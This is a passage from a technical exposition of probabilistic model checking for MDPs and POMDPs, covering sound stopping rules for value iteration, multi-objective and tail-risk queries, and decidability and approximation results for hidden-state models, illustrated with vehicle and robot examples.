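Each round divides the remaining error by four, so ten rounds bring the probability to within one in a million of its limit. Other models converge much more slowly. Forejt and colleagues timed the methods on a machine with 8 GB of memory. A consensus protocol with 166,016 states needed 70,681 rounds of value iteration and 369 seconds, while a network protocol with 1.46 million states needed only 118 rounds and 3.5 seconds. Policy iteration took 196 seconds on the consensus protocol and 5.7 on the network protocol. The fastest method overall, at 190 and 2.4 seconds, was Gauss-Seidel iteration, a form of value iteration that uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. They left linear programming out of the comparison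 because it could not handle models of this size.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration never quite reaches its limit, so the program needs a stopping rule. The usual one is to stop when no value has changed by more than a small threshold in the last round, but this does not guarantee a small error. In a run of the task example with a threshold of 0.001, Forejt and colleagues' program stopped at 0.7485, which is 0.0015 below the true value.

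The error can be much larger. Suppose each attempt at a manoeuvre succeeds with probability 10^-7 and otherwise leaves the vehicle where it was. A vehicle that keeps trying succeeds almost surely, so the true value is 1. With a threshold of 10^-6, value iteration changes the value from 0 to 10^-7 in the first round, then stops and returns that value. The graph search would prevent this mistake by identifying the probability as 1 in advance. It would not help if each attempt also ended in a crash with probability 10^-7. The true value would then be 0.5, and value iteration would still return 10^-7.

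Many programs also offer a relative rule, which compares the change with the value itself. With a relative threshold of 10^-6, the program runs for about 900,000 rounds on the crash version but still reports about 0.083 instead of 0.5.

Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, used a chain of 21 states to show that PRISM's value iteration can stop far from the correct answer. A run starts in the middle and finishes at each end with probability 0.5. It needs several lucky steps in a row to reach an end, because any unlucky step sends it back to the middle. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM's absolute stopping rule ended the computation after 10 rounds and gave a probability of 0.000977. Its relative rule stopped after 780 rounds and gave 0.198. PRISM reported both times that value iteration had converged.

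The chain is artificial, so it does not show how often engineers get wrong results. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues checked 294 combinations of model and requirement from PRISM's benchmark suite, using a threshold of 10^-6. The absolute rule gave an error above 10^-6 in 67 of them, but no error exceeded 0.01. They found a more serious error in separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, where value iteration gave 0.329 and a method with guaranteed bounds gave 0.687. Standard value iteration is therefore accurate enough on most familiar models, but its output does not show when a result is inaccurate.

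A discount factor would provide a safe stopping rule, because it makes distant steps count for less and so limits how much they can still add. Planning methods in artificial intelligence often use one. However, with discounting, the results are no longer the actual probability of a crash or the expected time in minutes.

### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, **interval iteration**, runs value iteration twice. One run starts at 0 in every state and approaches the true value from below. The other starts at 1, except in states known to have value 0, and approaches the true value from above. The program stops when the two results are within the threshold of each other and returns both as sound bounds. On the 21-state chain, this took 10,548 rounds and gave bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two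 groups found this stopping rule independently, and developers later built it into model checkers.

The guarantee does not make a slow model fast. In the crash version of the one-in-ten-million example, each round shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − 2 × 10^-7, so the program needs about 69 million rounds to bring it below 10^-6. Haddad and Monmege also prove a general limit on the number of rounds. If η is the smallest positive transition probability in the model and the agent has some chance of finishing within I steps from any state, whatever it does, the program needs at most about

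I × log(ε) / log(1 − η^I)

rounds to reach a gap of ε. The limit grows exponentially with I, although many models converge long before it.

The upper bound can also get stuck. If the vehicle can only take Short or wait, the upper run starts at 1 and computes max(0.9, 1) = 1 in every round, while the lower run stays at 0.9. The gap of 0.1 never closes because 1 also solves the equation.

Waiting at the start is the simplest case of an **end component**, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever, using actions that never leave the set and can take it between any two of its states. A vehicle that can park or drive around the block has end components almost everywhere. Haddad and Monmege merge each one into a single state and keep only the actions that may leave it. In the example, this removes the wait, and both runs reach 0.9 in one round. Merging does not change the maximum probability,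 because the agent can reach any state in the end component with probability 1 and leave from the best one. If an end component has no way out and does not contain the goal, the probability of reaching the goal from it is 0. The minimum probability is 0 in every end component outside the goal, since the agent can avoid the goal by staying inside.

Unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, expected costs have no natural upper limit, so Baier and colleagues first compute one from how often a run can return to each state. Any valid limit works, so if the engineer knows that always taking Long costs at most 100, the computation can start there. Five rounds then lower the upper bound to 30, 12.5, 8.125, 7.031 and 6.758, while the lower bound rises from 5 to 6.660. In Baier and colleagues' experiments, the initial limits were sometimes many orders of magnitude too high, but the number of rounds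 grew far less, and the increase in running time was mostly modest. The method still uses floating-point arithmetic, so the bounds remain subject to rounding errors.

Quatmann and Katoen's *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes its upper bounds during the run. In the one-in-ten-million example, after one attempt the vehicle has arrived with probability x = 10^-7 and is still trying with probability y = 1 − 2 × 10^-7. The true probability p satisfies p = x + y × p, so one round is enough to compute p = x/(1 − y) = 0.5. In a Markov chain with several unfinished states, the ratio x/(1 − y) varies from state to state, and the smallest and largest ratios are lower and upper bounds on all the true values.

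*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) first runs standard value iteration to get a lower bound. It then picks a candidate upper bound slightly above the lower bound and tests it by applying the Bellman equation once. If no state's value rises, the candidate is a true upper bound. Otherwise, the method resumes value iteration with a stricter threshold. In the one-in-ten-million example, the lower bound is 10^-7 and a candidate might be 1.1 × 10^-6. The equation raises that candidate to almost 1.2 × 10^-6, so the method rejects it. The method is efficient when standard value iteration was already accurate, but difficult models may need many retries and take longer than with interval iteration.

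### Ordered and repeated tasks

In the ordered delivery task, the best turn at a junction may depend on whether the vehicle already has the parcel. The program therefore translates the formula F (depot ∧ F customer) into an **automaton**, a machine that reads the labels along a run and records progress. Its three states are no parcel yet, parcel on board, and delivered.

Next, the program builds the **product** of the MDP and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair, such as "at the junction, parcel on board". A town with 400 locations gives at most 1,200 pairs. The task is now to reach a pair with "delivered", which the methods above can handle. The best strategy for the product is memoryless, and in the original model it uses the automaton's state as its memory. The automaton must be deterministic so that each run of the model matches exactly one run of the product, with the same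 probability.

Endless tasks such as GF depot need an automaton that accepts infinite runs. Model checkers generally use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets (L, K). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. An agent inside an end component can visit every state in it infinitely often, so the model checker looks for end components of the product that include a state from K and none from the matching L, then computes the maximum probability of reaching one.

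Forejt and colleagues apply this to a version of their task in which a failed system can restart. They compute the maximum probability that the system uses the risky procedure at least once and still finishes permanently. The product has three end components, only one of which satisfies the formula. The maximum is 1, because the system can restart after each failure and repeat the risky procedure until it succeeds.

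In the worst case, the automaton's size and the total running time are doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although the time is polynomial in the size of the model. Formulas without nested temporal operators need no automaton, and the running time is linear in their length. In practice, formulas tend to be short, and the size of the model is the larger problem. Even when the agent sees everything, no general algorithm can decide whether a single strategy exists that makes an arbitrary PCTL formula true.

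### Moving hazards

The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects in the model. If a vehicle drives on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and pedestrians may be in any cell, each pedestrian multiplies the number of states by 400.

| Pedestrians | States | Memory for one 8-byte number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 3.2 kB |
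| 1 | 160,000 | 1.28 MB |
| 2 | 64 million | 512 MB |
| 3 | 25.6 billion | 205 GB |

Interval iteration needs at least two numbers per state, and the program must also store the transitions. If three pedestrians can each move to any of five cells in a step, each action of the vehicle has up to 125 outcomes.

PRISM and Storm both offer a choice of computation engines. Three of PRISM's four engines rely partly or fully on decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns in a model only once. These work well for regular models and poorly for irregular ones. A solver can also save work by dividing the model into parts that a run cannot re-enter after leaving, and solving them one at a time, from last to first. In experiments by Baier and colleagues, this often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that other methods use simulation to find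 the states that matter most for the answer and update those more often.

Engineers can also verify components separately. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, a controller should warn a machine before shutting it down, but omits the warning with probability 0.2. Without a warning, the machine fails to shut down properly with probability 0.1. The program first checks that the controller gives its warning in time with probability at least 0.8. Assuming only this about the controller, it then checks that the machine avoids failure with probability at least 0.98. Together these results prove the requirement for the whole system without the program having to build the joint model. This saves computation only if the assumption is much simpler than the component it describes, and such an assumption is hard to find when a vehicle and a pedestrian react to each other at every step.

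### Safety and cost together

The two-route vehicle can travel with no risk of a crash at an expected cost of 6.67, or with a 10% risk at a cost of 2. An engineer may want a compromise, such as the lowest expected journey cost among strategies that arrive safely with probability at least 0.95. The journey ends at the goal or in a crash, and the safety condition prevents the vehicle from lowering its expected cost by crashing too often.

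A linear program can answer this query, with variables that count visits instead of giving values to states. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For every state in which the journey continues, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, including 1 for the initial state. In the two-route example, this gives

y(Short) + y(Long) = 1 + 0.25 × y(Long)

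The probability of arriving safely is 0.9 × y(Short) + 0.75 × y(Long), and the expected cost is 2 × y(Short) + 5 × y(Long). Using the balance equation to eliminate y(Short) turns these into 0.9 + 0.075 × y(Long) and 2 + 3.5 × y(Long). A 0.95 probability of arriving safely therefore requires y(Long) = 2/3. Then y(Short) = 1/2, and the expected cost is 13/3, or about 4.33.

The program turns the counts into a strategy by dividing each action's count by the total for its state. Each time the vehicle is at the start, it takes Long with probability (2/3)/(7/6) = 4/7 and Short with probability 3/7. It can get the same result by tossing a fair coin once and keeping to the chosen route. It then uses each route for half its journeys, giving a safety of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 and a cost of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.67 = 4.33.

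No strategy without chance can match this. A deterministic vehicle can only decide how many times to try Long before switching to Short.

| Strategy | Probability of safe arrival | Expected journey cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short at once | 0.9 | 2 |
| Fair coin, tossed once | 0.95 | 4.33 |
| Long once, then Short | 0.975 | 5.5 |
| Long twice, then Short | 0.99375 | 6.375 |
| Always Long | 1 | 6.67 |

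The lowest expected cost of any deterministic strategy that meets the requirement is 5.5, because such a strategy has to be safer than necessary. With a single objective, a mixture of actions is never better than the best action, but a mixture can meet a threshold exactly. Meeting the threshold doesn't settle whether an engineer should accept the mixture, because the 0.95 is an average over journeys, and on half of them the vehicle takes a route with a known crash risk of one in ten.

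All five strategies lie on a straight line, the **Pareto curve** of this example, where the vehicle cannot improve safety without raising the cost. Each extra percentage point of safety adds about 0.47 to the cost. Instead of setting a threshold, an engineer could assign a penalty to a crash and minimise the total cost. Short is best if the penalty is below 46.7, and Long is best if it is above. At exactly 46.7, all five strategies are equally good. A threshold can therefore single out the 0.95 strategy, but no penalty can.

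With more objectives, the curve becomes a surface. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce one for a mobile robot that must balance avoiding collisions, reaching its target and limiting energy use. If the objectives are LTL formulas, the program first builds the product of the model with an automaton for each formula, and the strategy may need memory as well as randomness.

### Objectives in order of priority

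A threshold is hard to choose when the engineer does not know what is achievable. If a robot has to inspect every office in a building and one door is locked, no strategy completes the task and the minimum expected cost of completing it is infinite, but the robot should still inspect the other offices. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) ranks the objectives for such cases. The robot first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises the progress it makes if completion is impossible, and finally minimises the expected time or cost.

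The program computes the strategy by lexicographic value iteration on the product of the model and the task's automaton. In each state, it compares actions by the probability of completing the task, breaks ties by progress, and considers cost only if actions are still tied. Because the robot never gives up a higher-priority objective for a lower one, it has no reason to randomize between actions, so a deterministic strategy with finite memory is enough. The program can then compute more detailed figures for the strategy, such as the expected cost of successful runs.

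In the two-route example, this ordering always selects Long, even if an attempt cost 500 and Short crashed only once in a million trips. Ranking is therefore suitable when any gain in the first objective justifies any increase in cost. Otherwise, a threshold or a Pareto curve is better. Ranking also requires care with approximate values. The computed probabilities of two actions may differ in the ninth decimal place when the true probabilities are equal, and a program that treats this difference as real will choose between the actions without comparing their costs.

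### Rare large losses

Expected cost is an average, so it doesn't show whether rare journeys cost far more. Always taking Long costs 6.67 on average, but one journey in 64 costs more than 15. An engineer can limit the probability of such journeys with a second requirement. Forejt and colleagues give the example of reaching a good state with probability at least 0.98 while taking more than 10 steps with probability at most 0.3. This kind of requirement doesn't account for how far a journey exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 15, a journey that costs 16 counts the same as one that costs 1,000.

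Tail-risk measures account for the size of the excess. The most common is **conditional value at risk**, the average cost of the worst journeys, such as the worst 5 per cent. Suppose the two-route vehicle can also take a ferry from the start, which always reaches the goal at a cost of 7. The following strategies are all perfectly safe.

| Strategy | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
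| Always Long | 6.67 | 17.08 |
| Long once, then the ferry | 6.75 | 12 |
| Ferry at once | 7 | 7 |

The strategy with the lowest average also has the worst tail. Taking the ferry instead would add only 0.33 to the average and reduce the tail from 17.08 to 7.

The Bellman equation for expected cost cannot minimise this measure directly, because the best action may depend on how much the vehicle has already spent. A program can get around this with a different formula. For a journey cost C and a worst fraction α, the conditional value at risk is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

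t + (expected amount by which C exceeds t) / α

For always taking Long with α = 0.05, the best t is 15. The expected excess over 15 is 0.104, so the result is 15 + 0.104/0.05 = 17.08. For any fixed t, minimising the expected excess is an ordinary expected-cost problem on a model that also records the cost so far, up to t. The program solves this problem for different values of t and keeps the best result. Recording the cost multiplies the number of states, which adds to the difficulty that moving hazards already cause.

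The model is also most likely to be wrong about the tail. If a closed road makes several attempts at Long fail in a row, the average cost will rise somewhat, but the cost of the worst 5 per cent of journeys may be many times what the model predicts.

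## Why hidden hazards rule out a general exact method

The methods for MDPs work on a finite set of states. A POMDP has a fully observable equivalent, the belief MDP, but it usually has infinitely many states. No program can approximate the probability of reaching a goal as closely as necessary for every POMDP, even by covering the beliefs more finely.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, trace this result to two older papers. Work by Condon and Lipton (1989) implies that it is **undecidable** whether a POMDP's highest probability of reaching the goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. This means that no algorithm answers correctly for every such POMDP. An algorithm that always came within 1/6 of the true value would solve this problem, because its answer would be above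 1/2 in the first case and below 1/2 in the second. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/3 either. For comparison, a program that returns 1/2 for every model is never wrong by more than 1/2.

The safe reachability probability is no easier to compute, since a model without hazards is just a special case.

### A blind vehicle's strategy is a word

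The proof uses POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing useful. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that these "blind" models are equivalent to probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves to a random next state after each letter, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The probability that it accepts the word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state.

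Such an automaton becomes a POMDP if each letter is an action and all states give the same observation. An added action, "stop", leads to the goal from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other. The agent has nothing to react to, so a deterministic strategy that stops is just a fixed word followed by "stop". Choosing between words at random only averages their acceptance probabilities. The highest probability of reaching the goal is therefore the highest acceptance probability that words can attain or approach, and an algorithm that computed the former for every POMDP would also compute the latter for every automaton.

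No algorithm can find it, because an automaton can check the work of a computer. Suppose the word is a supposed record of a program's run up to the moment it halts. The automaton must check that each line follows from the one before, which can mean comparing counts far larger than its number of states. It can do this with coin tosses. Suppose the word contains n letters a and then m letters b. If the automaton tosses a coin twice for every a, the probability that all the tosses come up heads is 4^−n. If it tosses twice for every b instead, the probability is 4^−m, and if it tosses once for every letter, the probability is 2^−(n+m). The sum of the first two probabilities equals twice the third if n = m, and is larger otherwise. For n = 3 and m = 4, the sum is 5/256 and twice the third is 4/256. In each test, the automaton only has to remember whether a tail has come up yet.

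More tosses per letter widen the difference, and a word that repeats the record many times gives these rare events enough chances to happen. With such tests, an automaton can accept a true record with high probability and any false one with low probability. It therefore accepts some word with high probability if the program halts, and every word with low probability if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

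### An optimum that no strategy attains

In the two-lane example, suppose the vehicle looks until one reading has occurred d more times than the other, and then crosses in the lane that seems free. It crashes with probability 1/(9^d + 1). Each look increases the correct reading's lead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the expected number of looks is d/0.8 × (9^d − 1)/(9^d + 1).

| Lead before crossing | Probability of a crash | Expected looks | Expected cost until the trip ends |
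|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.0122 | 2.44 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 0.00137 | 3.74 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 0.00015 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

After the first few looks, raising the lead by one adds about 1.25 to the cost and divides the risk by about nine. The risk never reaches 0, however long the vehicle looks.

Pmax=?[¬crash U goal] is therefore 1, although strategies can only get arbitrarily close to that probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues similarly define Rmin as the greatest lower bound on expected cost over all strategies. Here Rmin=?[F goal] is infinite, because every strategy has some chance of never reaching the goal, which makes its expected cost infinite.

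In a POMDP, reaching the goal with probability 1 and getting arbitrarily close to 1 are separate questions. Asadi and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, but that it is undecidable whether strategies can get arbitrarily close to 1.

The difficulty comes from the lack of a general way to compute converging upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the goal, not from strategies that need infinite memory. As Fijalkow and colleagues point out, any strategy that eventually reaches the goal with probability p does so within some finite number of steps with probability almost p, and a strategy that stops there needs only finite memory. A program can compute the best probability for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and these lower bounds converge to the true value. If the true value is above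 2/3, the program will eventually prove it, but if the value is below 1/3, the lower bounds cannot rule out that a much longer strategy would do better.

### Requirements a program can still handle

With a limit of k steps, there are finitely many histories. A program can explore them one branch at a time using little memory, but the number of branches grows exponentially with k. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are about 60 million histories of ten steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that deciding whether a strategy can achieve a given total within the horizon is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and all known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

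Discounting reduces an endless problem to a finite one. If no action costs more than 5 and each step counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 180 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. But discounting also changes the best strategy. Suppose the two-lane vehicle maximises its probability of arrival, discounted by 0.95 for every action. At a lead of two, crossing is worth 0.95 × 0.988 = 0.938, while looking once more is worth at most 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The vehicle therefore crosses and accepts a crash risk of one in 82, although another look is always better under the original query, which has no discount.

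Almost-sure reachability is decidable because it depends only on the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability, and not on the exact probabilities. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) use this fact in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* to replace the infinite set of beliefs with a finite belief-support MDP. Suppose a strategy reaches the goal almost surely from a belief of 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in another. Its overall probability of success is a weighted average of its probabilities from the two states, so it can equal 1 only if both are 1. The same strategy therefore also succeeds almost surely from a belief of 0.2 and 0.8. A model with 20 states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 1,048,575 supports.

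The program starts with every support as a candidate and makes repeated passes. In each pass, it permits an action only if every support that may result is still a candidate. It then removes any support containing a state from which no sequence of permitted actions can lead to the goal. Once a pass removes nothing, the agent can succeed from any remaining support by choosing among the permitted actions at random.

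The program has to check each state in a support separately. Suppose a gate is either working or permanently jammed, and each attempt opens a working gate with probability 0.5. An attempt from the support {working, jammed} may open the gate, so a search that used only supports would wrongly indicate that a vehicle that keeps trying gets through almost surely, even though it never gets through if the gate is jammed.

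In the two-lane example, looking never removes either lane from the support, and crossing in either lane may lead to a crash. The program therefore rules out almost-sure arrival without computing any beliefs. If the vehicle knew which lane was blocked, it could succeed with certainty, but the two cases need different actions. Zhou and colleagues use strategies that succeed from only some of the possible states to derive a lower bound on the probability of success. If a belief assigns probability 0.988 to a set of states from which one strategy succeeds almost surely, the agent can succeed with probability at least 0.988.

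The answer changes if each look gives no reading half the time but is never wrong when it does give one. The vehicle can then look until it gets a reading, which takes two looks on average, and cross safely. Rmin=?[F goal] falls from infinity to 4. For almost-sure arrival, a sensor that often gives no reading is better than one that occasionally puts the obstruction in the wrong lane.

Support analysis also covers some endless tasks, such as GF depot, but not tasks of the form FG parked. Asadi and colleagues report that even the almost-sure question is undecidable for tasks of that form.

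The minimum expected cost can also be approximated as closely as needed if every action has a positive cost. Fijalkow and colleagues mention Goal-HSVI, a 2018 algorithm by Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, which has convergence guarantees for this problem. To see why positive costs help, suppose every action costs at least 1, and that from every support where almost-sure arrival is possible, the agent has a known strategy with an expected cost of at most U. The best strategy also has an expected cost of at most U, so it takes at most U steps on average and is still running after n steps with probability at most U/n. A program can plan for n steps and then switch to the known strategy, which adds at most U × U/n to the minimum. With U = 10, planning for 1,000 steps keeps the error to 0.1 or less.

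The argument does not apply to Pmax, where steps have no cost and nothing limits how long a good strategy may spend gathering information. An engineer can avoid this problem by assigning a cost to a crash. If a crash costs 1,000 and ends the trip, the two-lane problem has positive costs and a finite answer. Of the strategies in the table, crossing at a lead of three then has the lowest total cost, 7.11, compared with 16.63 for a lead of two and 7.15 for a lead of four. However, the engineer must be willing to choose a cost for a crash, and the result is a cost rather than the maximum probability of arriving safely.

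### Staying safe for ever

Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of avoiding a hazard forever in every POMDP, but that no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP. For the first result, they cite *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2025).

For safety, upper bounds are easier to obtain than lower bounds. The best probability of avoiding the hazard for n steps is never below the best probability of avoiding it for ever, and it falls towards that value as n grows. The program also needs lower bounds, so it must recognise when the agent can stay safe from then on. Support analysis finds the sets of states from which a single strategy avoids the hazard with certainty, but the agent's belief may never settle on such a set. In an example from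 Bertrand and colleagues, an agent with only one action keeps seeing the same observation. After n of these observations, the probability that it is still in danger is 2/(3^n + 1), which approaches 0 but never reaches it.

Because no general exact method exists, the program accepts a small error ε. It treats a belief as safe if at least 1 − ε of its probability lies on a set of states from which the agent can avoid the hazard with certainty. With ε = 1/8, the agent in the example counts as safe after three observations, when the remaining probability of danger is 2/28. Stopping there changes the final answer by at most ε.

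It remains to show that the program does not continue forever through beliefs that it cannot treat as safe. Suppose we ignore every state in such a belief with a probability below ε/N, where N is the number of states in the model. The ignored states have a total probability below ε, so if the remaining states formed a safe set, the program would already have stopped. Every strategy starting from the remaining states therefore has some chance of reaching the hazard. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this chance has a positive minimum β, shared by all such beliefs and strategies. A run that never reaches a safe belief is exposed to this risk repeatedly, so it almost surely enters the hazard. The program can therefore explore the beliefs to a finite depth at which very little probability remains undecided.

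The proof gives a β far too small to predict the running time. For the nine-state model of the two-lane example and ε = 0.01, β is about 10^−3025.

The same reasoning fails for reaching a goal because an undecided agent can wait without lowering its chance of success. The two-lane vehicle can keep looking forever, so the probability that it is still undecided need not shrink. In an MDP, a program can find and merge the end components where an agent may wait. In the belief MDP, however, waiting can change the belief at every step, and there may be infinitely many beliefs to merge.

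For many vehicles, the general guarantee therefore covers the less useful query, since they can satisfy G ¬crash by staying where they are. The guarantee is more useful for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. It also extends to reaching a goal if every trip must end. For example, if every action carries at least a 1% risk of a breakdown that ends the trip, fewer than one trip in 1,000 is still under way after 700 actions. The program can count these trips first as failures and then as successes to get a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. Bertrand and colleagues call such models "stopping".

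### Hazards that stay where they are

Other restrictions on the model make the probability of reaching a goal approximable. Fijalkow and colleagues define a POMDP as **posterior-deterministic** if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states in the belief support can therefore shrink but not grow, and although the agent may not know the current state, once it does, it never loses track of it.

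The two-lane example belongs to this class because the obstruction does not move and the vehicle sees each reading, but the model needs one small change. Its initial state places the obstruction at random without showing the vehicle where, so the same observation can lead to two different states. Starting with the obstruction in place and a belief of 0.5 for each lane removes this problem. A town with unknown but permanent road closures is also in the class if the vehicle sees its own position. The class contains every MDP with a fixed hidden setting, such as an unknown fault, and a prior probability for each possible setting.

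A model with a pedestrian wandering behind parked vans is outside the class, because even if the vehicle knew where he was a moment ago, it would not know where he is now.

The algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues explores the tree of possible beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value. An ordinary search can go on for ever without closing the gap, so they add three operations:

- **Split.** Sometimes the agent can stay within a group of supports for as long as it likes while its observations slowly reveal the hidden state. The algorithm then values the belief as if the agent already knew everything it could learn there. In the two-lane example, this replaces an endless series of looks with one calculation, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
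- **Exit.** If staying reveals nothing, only finitely many beliefs are possible inside the group, and the algorithm compares the ways out. With a sensor that gives "left" and "right" equally often wherever the obstruction is, looking is useless, and the best exit is to cross with a success probability of 0.5.
- **Cut.** The algorithm discards any state whose probability has become tiny. If the vehicle initially gives the gate an even chance of working, then after ten failed attempts the probability that it works is 1/1,025. This never reaches 0, and without a cut the search would consider further attempts for ever.

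Each split or cut shrinks the support, which never grows in this class, so each branch of the tree contains a limited number of splits and cuts. This also limits the total error from cuts. If the hazard could move unseen, discarded states could return to the support, and the errors could add up without limit.

The algorithm takes triply exponential time to decide whether the value is at least v + ε or below v. Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a faster method exists.

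### Hazards that sometimes reveal themselves

**Revealing** POMDPs allow moving hazards. In these models, every transition into a state has at least a small positive probability of giving the agent a signal that identifies that state exactly.

A vehicle that gets an exact position fix with probability 0.1 at each step is in this class if the rest of the state is visible, unless the route includes a tunnel where no fix is possible. The wandering pedestrian case is also in the class if the vehicle has some chance of an unmistakable sighting at every step, wherever he is. It is excluded if the detector always leaves some doubt about his position, however accurate the detector is.

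The original two-lane example is therefore not revealing. Suppose that with each look, the vehicle also has a 1% chance of receiving a message from a roadside beacon that correctly names the blocked lane. The vehicle can now wait for the message and cross without risk. This takes 100 looks on average, so Rmin=?[F goal] falls from infinity to 102. The maximum probability of a safe arrival is still 1, but the vehicle can now attain it.

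Asadi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching the goal in revealing POMDPs in exponential time. They first change the task so that the agent must both reach the goal and know that it has. Adding an action that announces success or failure makes this task equivalent to the original. If the agent chooses at random among the actions that do not lower the best achievable probability, it has at least a fixed chance, within a fixed number of steps, of learning that it has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. The probability that it has learned neither shrinks geometrically, so a finite horizon is enough. The algorithm uses a finite selection of the beliefs within that horizon to avoid computing them all.

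The result also covers tasks that never end and are specified in LTL. Optimal strategies always exist in this class, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also reach exactly 1, as in an MDP.

### Individual models

Undecidability means that no single program can solve every POMDP, but a program may still solve a particular one. The two-lane example needs only a few lines of algebra. If transitions and observations are deterministic and only the starting state is uncertain, the agent can have only finitely many beliefs, and the methods for MDPs apply directly. A model outside both classes above can also be easy to solve. For example, if a vehicle learns its exact position one step late, the model is in general not posterior-deterministic, but the engineer can convert it to an MDP by storing the last known position and the action taken since.

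Conversely, a proof that an algorithm exists does not make a problem practical to solve, as the triply exponential running time shows. For models in neither class, PRISM and Storm compute sound lower and upper bounds, but these are not guaranteed in general to meet. If the bounds for one model come within 0.001 of each other, its value is known to that precision, even though no method can achieve this for every model.

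## Bounding the answers when hazards are hidden

Most questions about a POMDP can be answered without its exact value. Suppose an engineer asks whether some strategy brings the two-lane vehicle across safely with probability at least 0.95. One candidate is to look until one reading has occurred two more times than the other, then cross in the lane that seems free. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.988 at an expected cost of 4.44, so the answer is yes regardless of the maximum probability.

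The same strategy falls short of a threshold of 0.99, but a better one may exist, since the only upper bound so far is the trivial one of 1. In this case, waiting for a lead of three gives 0.9986, which meets the threshold. In general, a program computes a lower and an upper bound on the maximum. Some strategy meets the threshold if it is below the lower bound, and none does if it is above the upper bound. If the threshold lies between the bounds, Norman and colleagues tighten them and try again.

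Any single strategy gives a lower bound on a maximum probability or an upper bound on a minimum cost. The opposite bound is harder to find because it must hold for all strategies. It matters most when an opponent makes the choices. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intruder trying to reach a sensitive location. An ordinary MDP would exaggerate the danger by letting the intruder see the whole state. To show that the location is safe enough, the engineer needs an upper bound on the maximum probability that an intruder who sees only part of the state reaches it.

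### The belief MDP

The methods in this section work on the **belief MDP**, the fully visible MDP whose states are the beliefs of the POMDP. It has the same actions as the POMDP. After each action, the agent receives an observation and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The probability that an action leads from belief b to belief b′ is therefore the total probability of the observations that produce b′. The cost of an action in b is its average cost over the states, weighted by their probabilities in b. A belief counts as a goal if every state in its support is a goal state.

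In the two-lane example, looking from the belief 0.5 has cost 1 and leads to 0.9 or 0.1, with probability 0.5 each. Looking from 0.9 leads to 0.988 with probability 0.82 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.18. Crossing on the right from 0.9 leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1. The Bellman equations hold as in any MDP, but each belief has its own equation.

Each action leads to at most one new belief per observation, so a program can list the beliefs that the agent may reach from the start. The list never ends for the two lanes, but it does for some other models, and methods for MDPs then give the answer directly. Bork and colleagues found that the list ends for every model on which Norman and colleagues had tested their approximation. One of these models, Crypt, has 1,972 states but only 912 reachable beliefs, and Storm computed the answer, 0.33, in 3.5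 seconds. PRISM's approximation, with about 50,000 beliefs, had taken 20 seconds to place the answer between 0.33 and 0.79. Checking whether the list ends is therefore worthwhile before approximating.

### Filling in the values between beliefs

When the list does not end, PRISM computes values for a finite grid of beliefs and estimates the rest by interpolation. This can make a maximum probability too high but never too low. If the vehicle fixes its strategy from now on, its probability of success from belief b is a weighted average of its probabilities from the individual states, so it follows a straight line as b goes from 0 to 1. The maximum over all strategies is the upper edge of these lines, which is convex, so a chord between two of its points never passes below it. A minimum cost is the lower edge of such lines, which is concave, so interpolation gives a lower bound.

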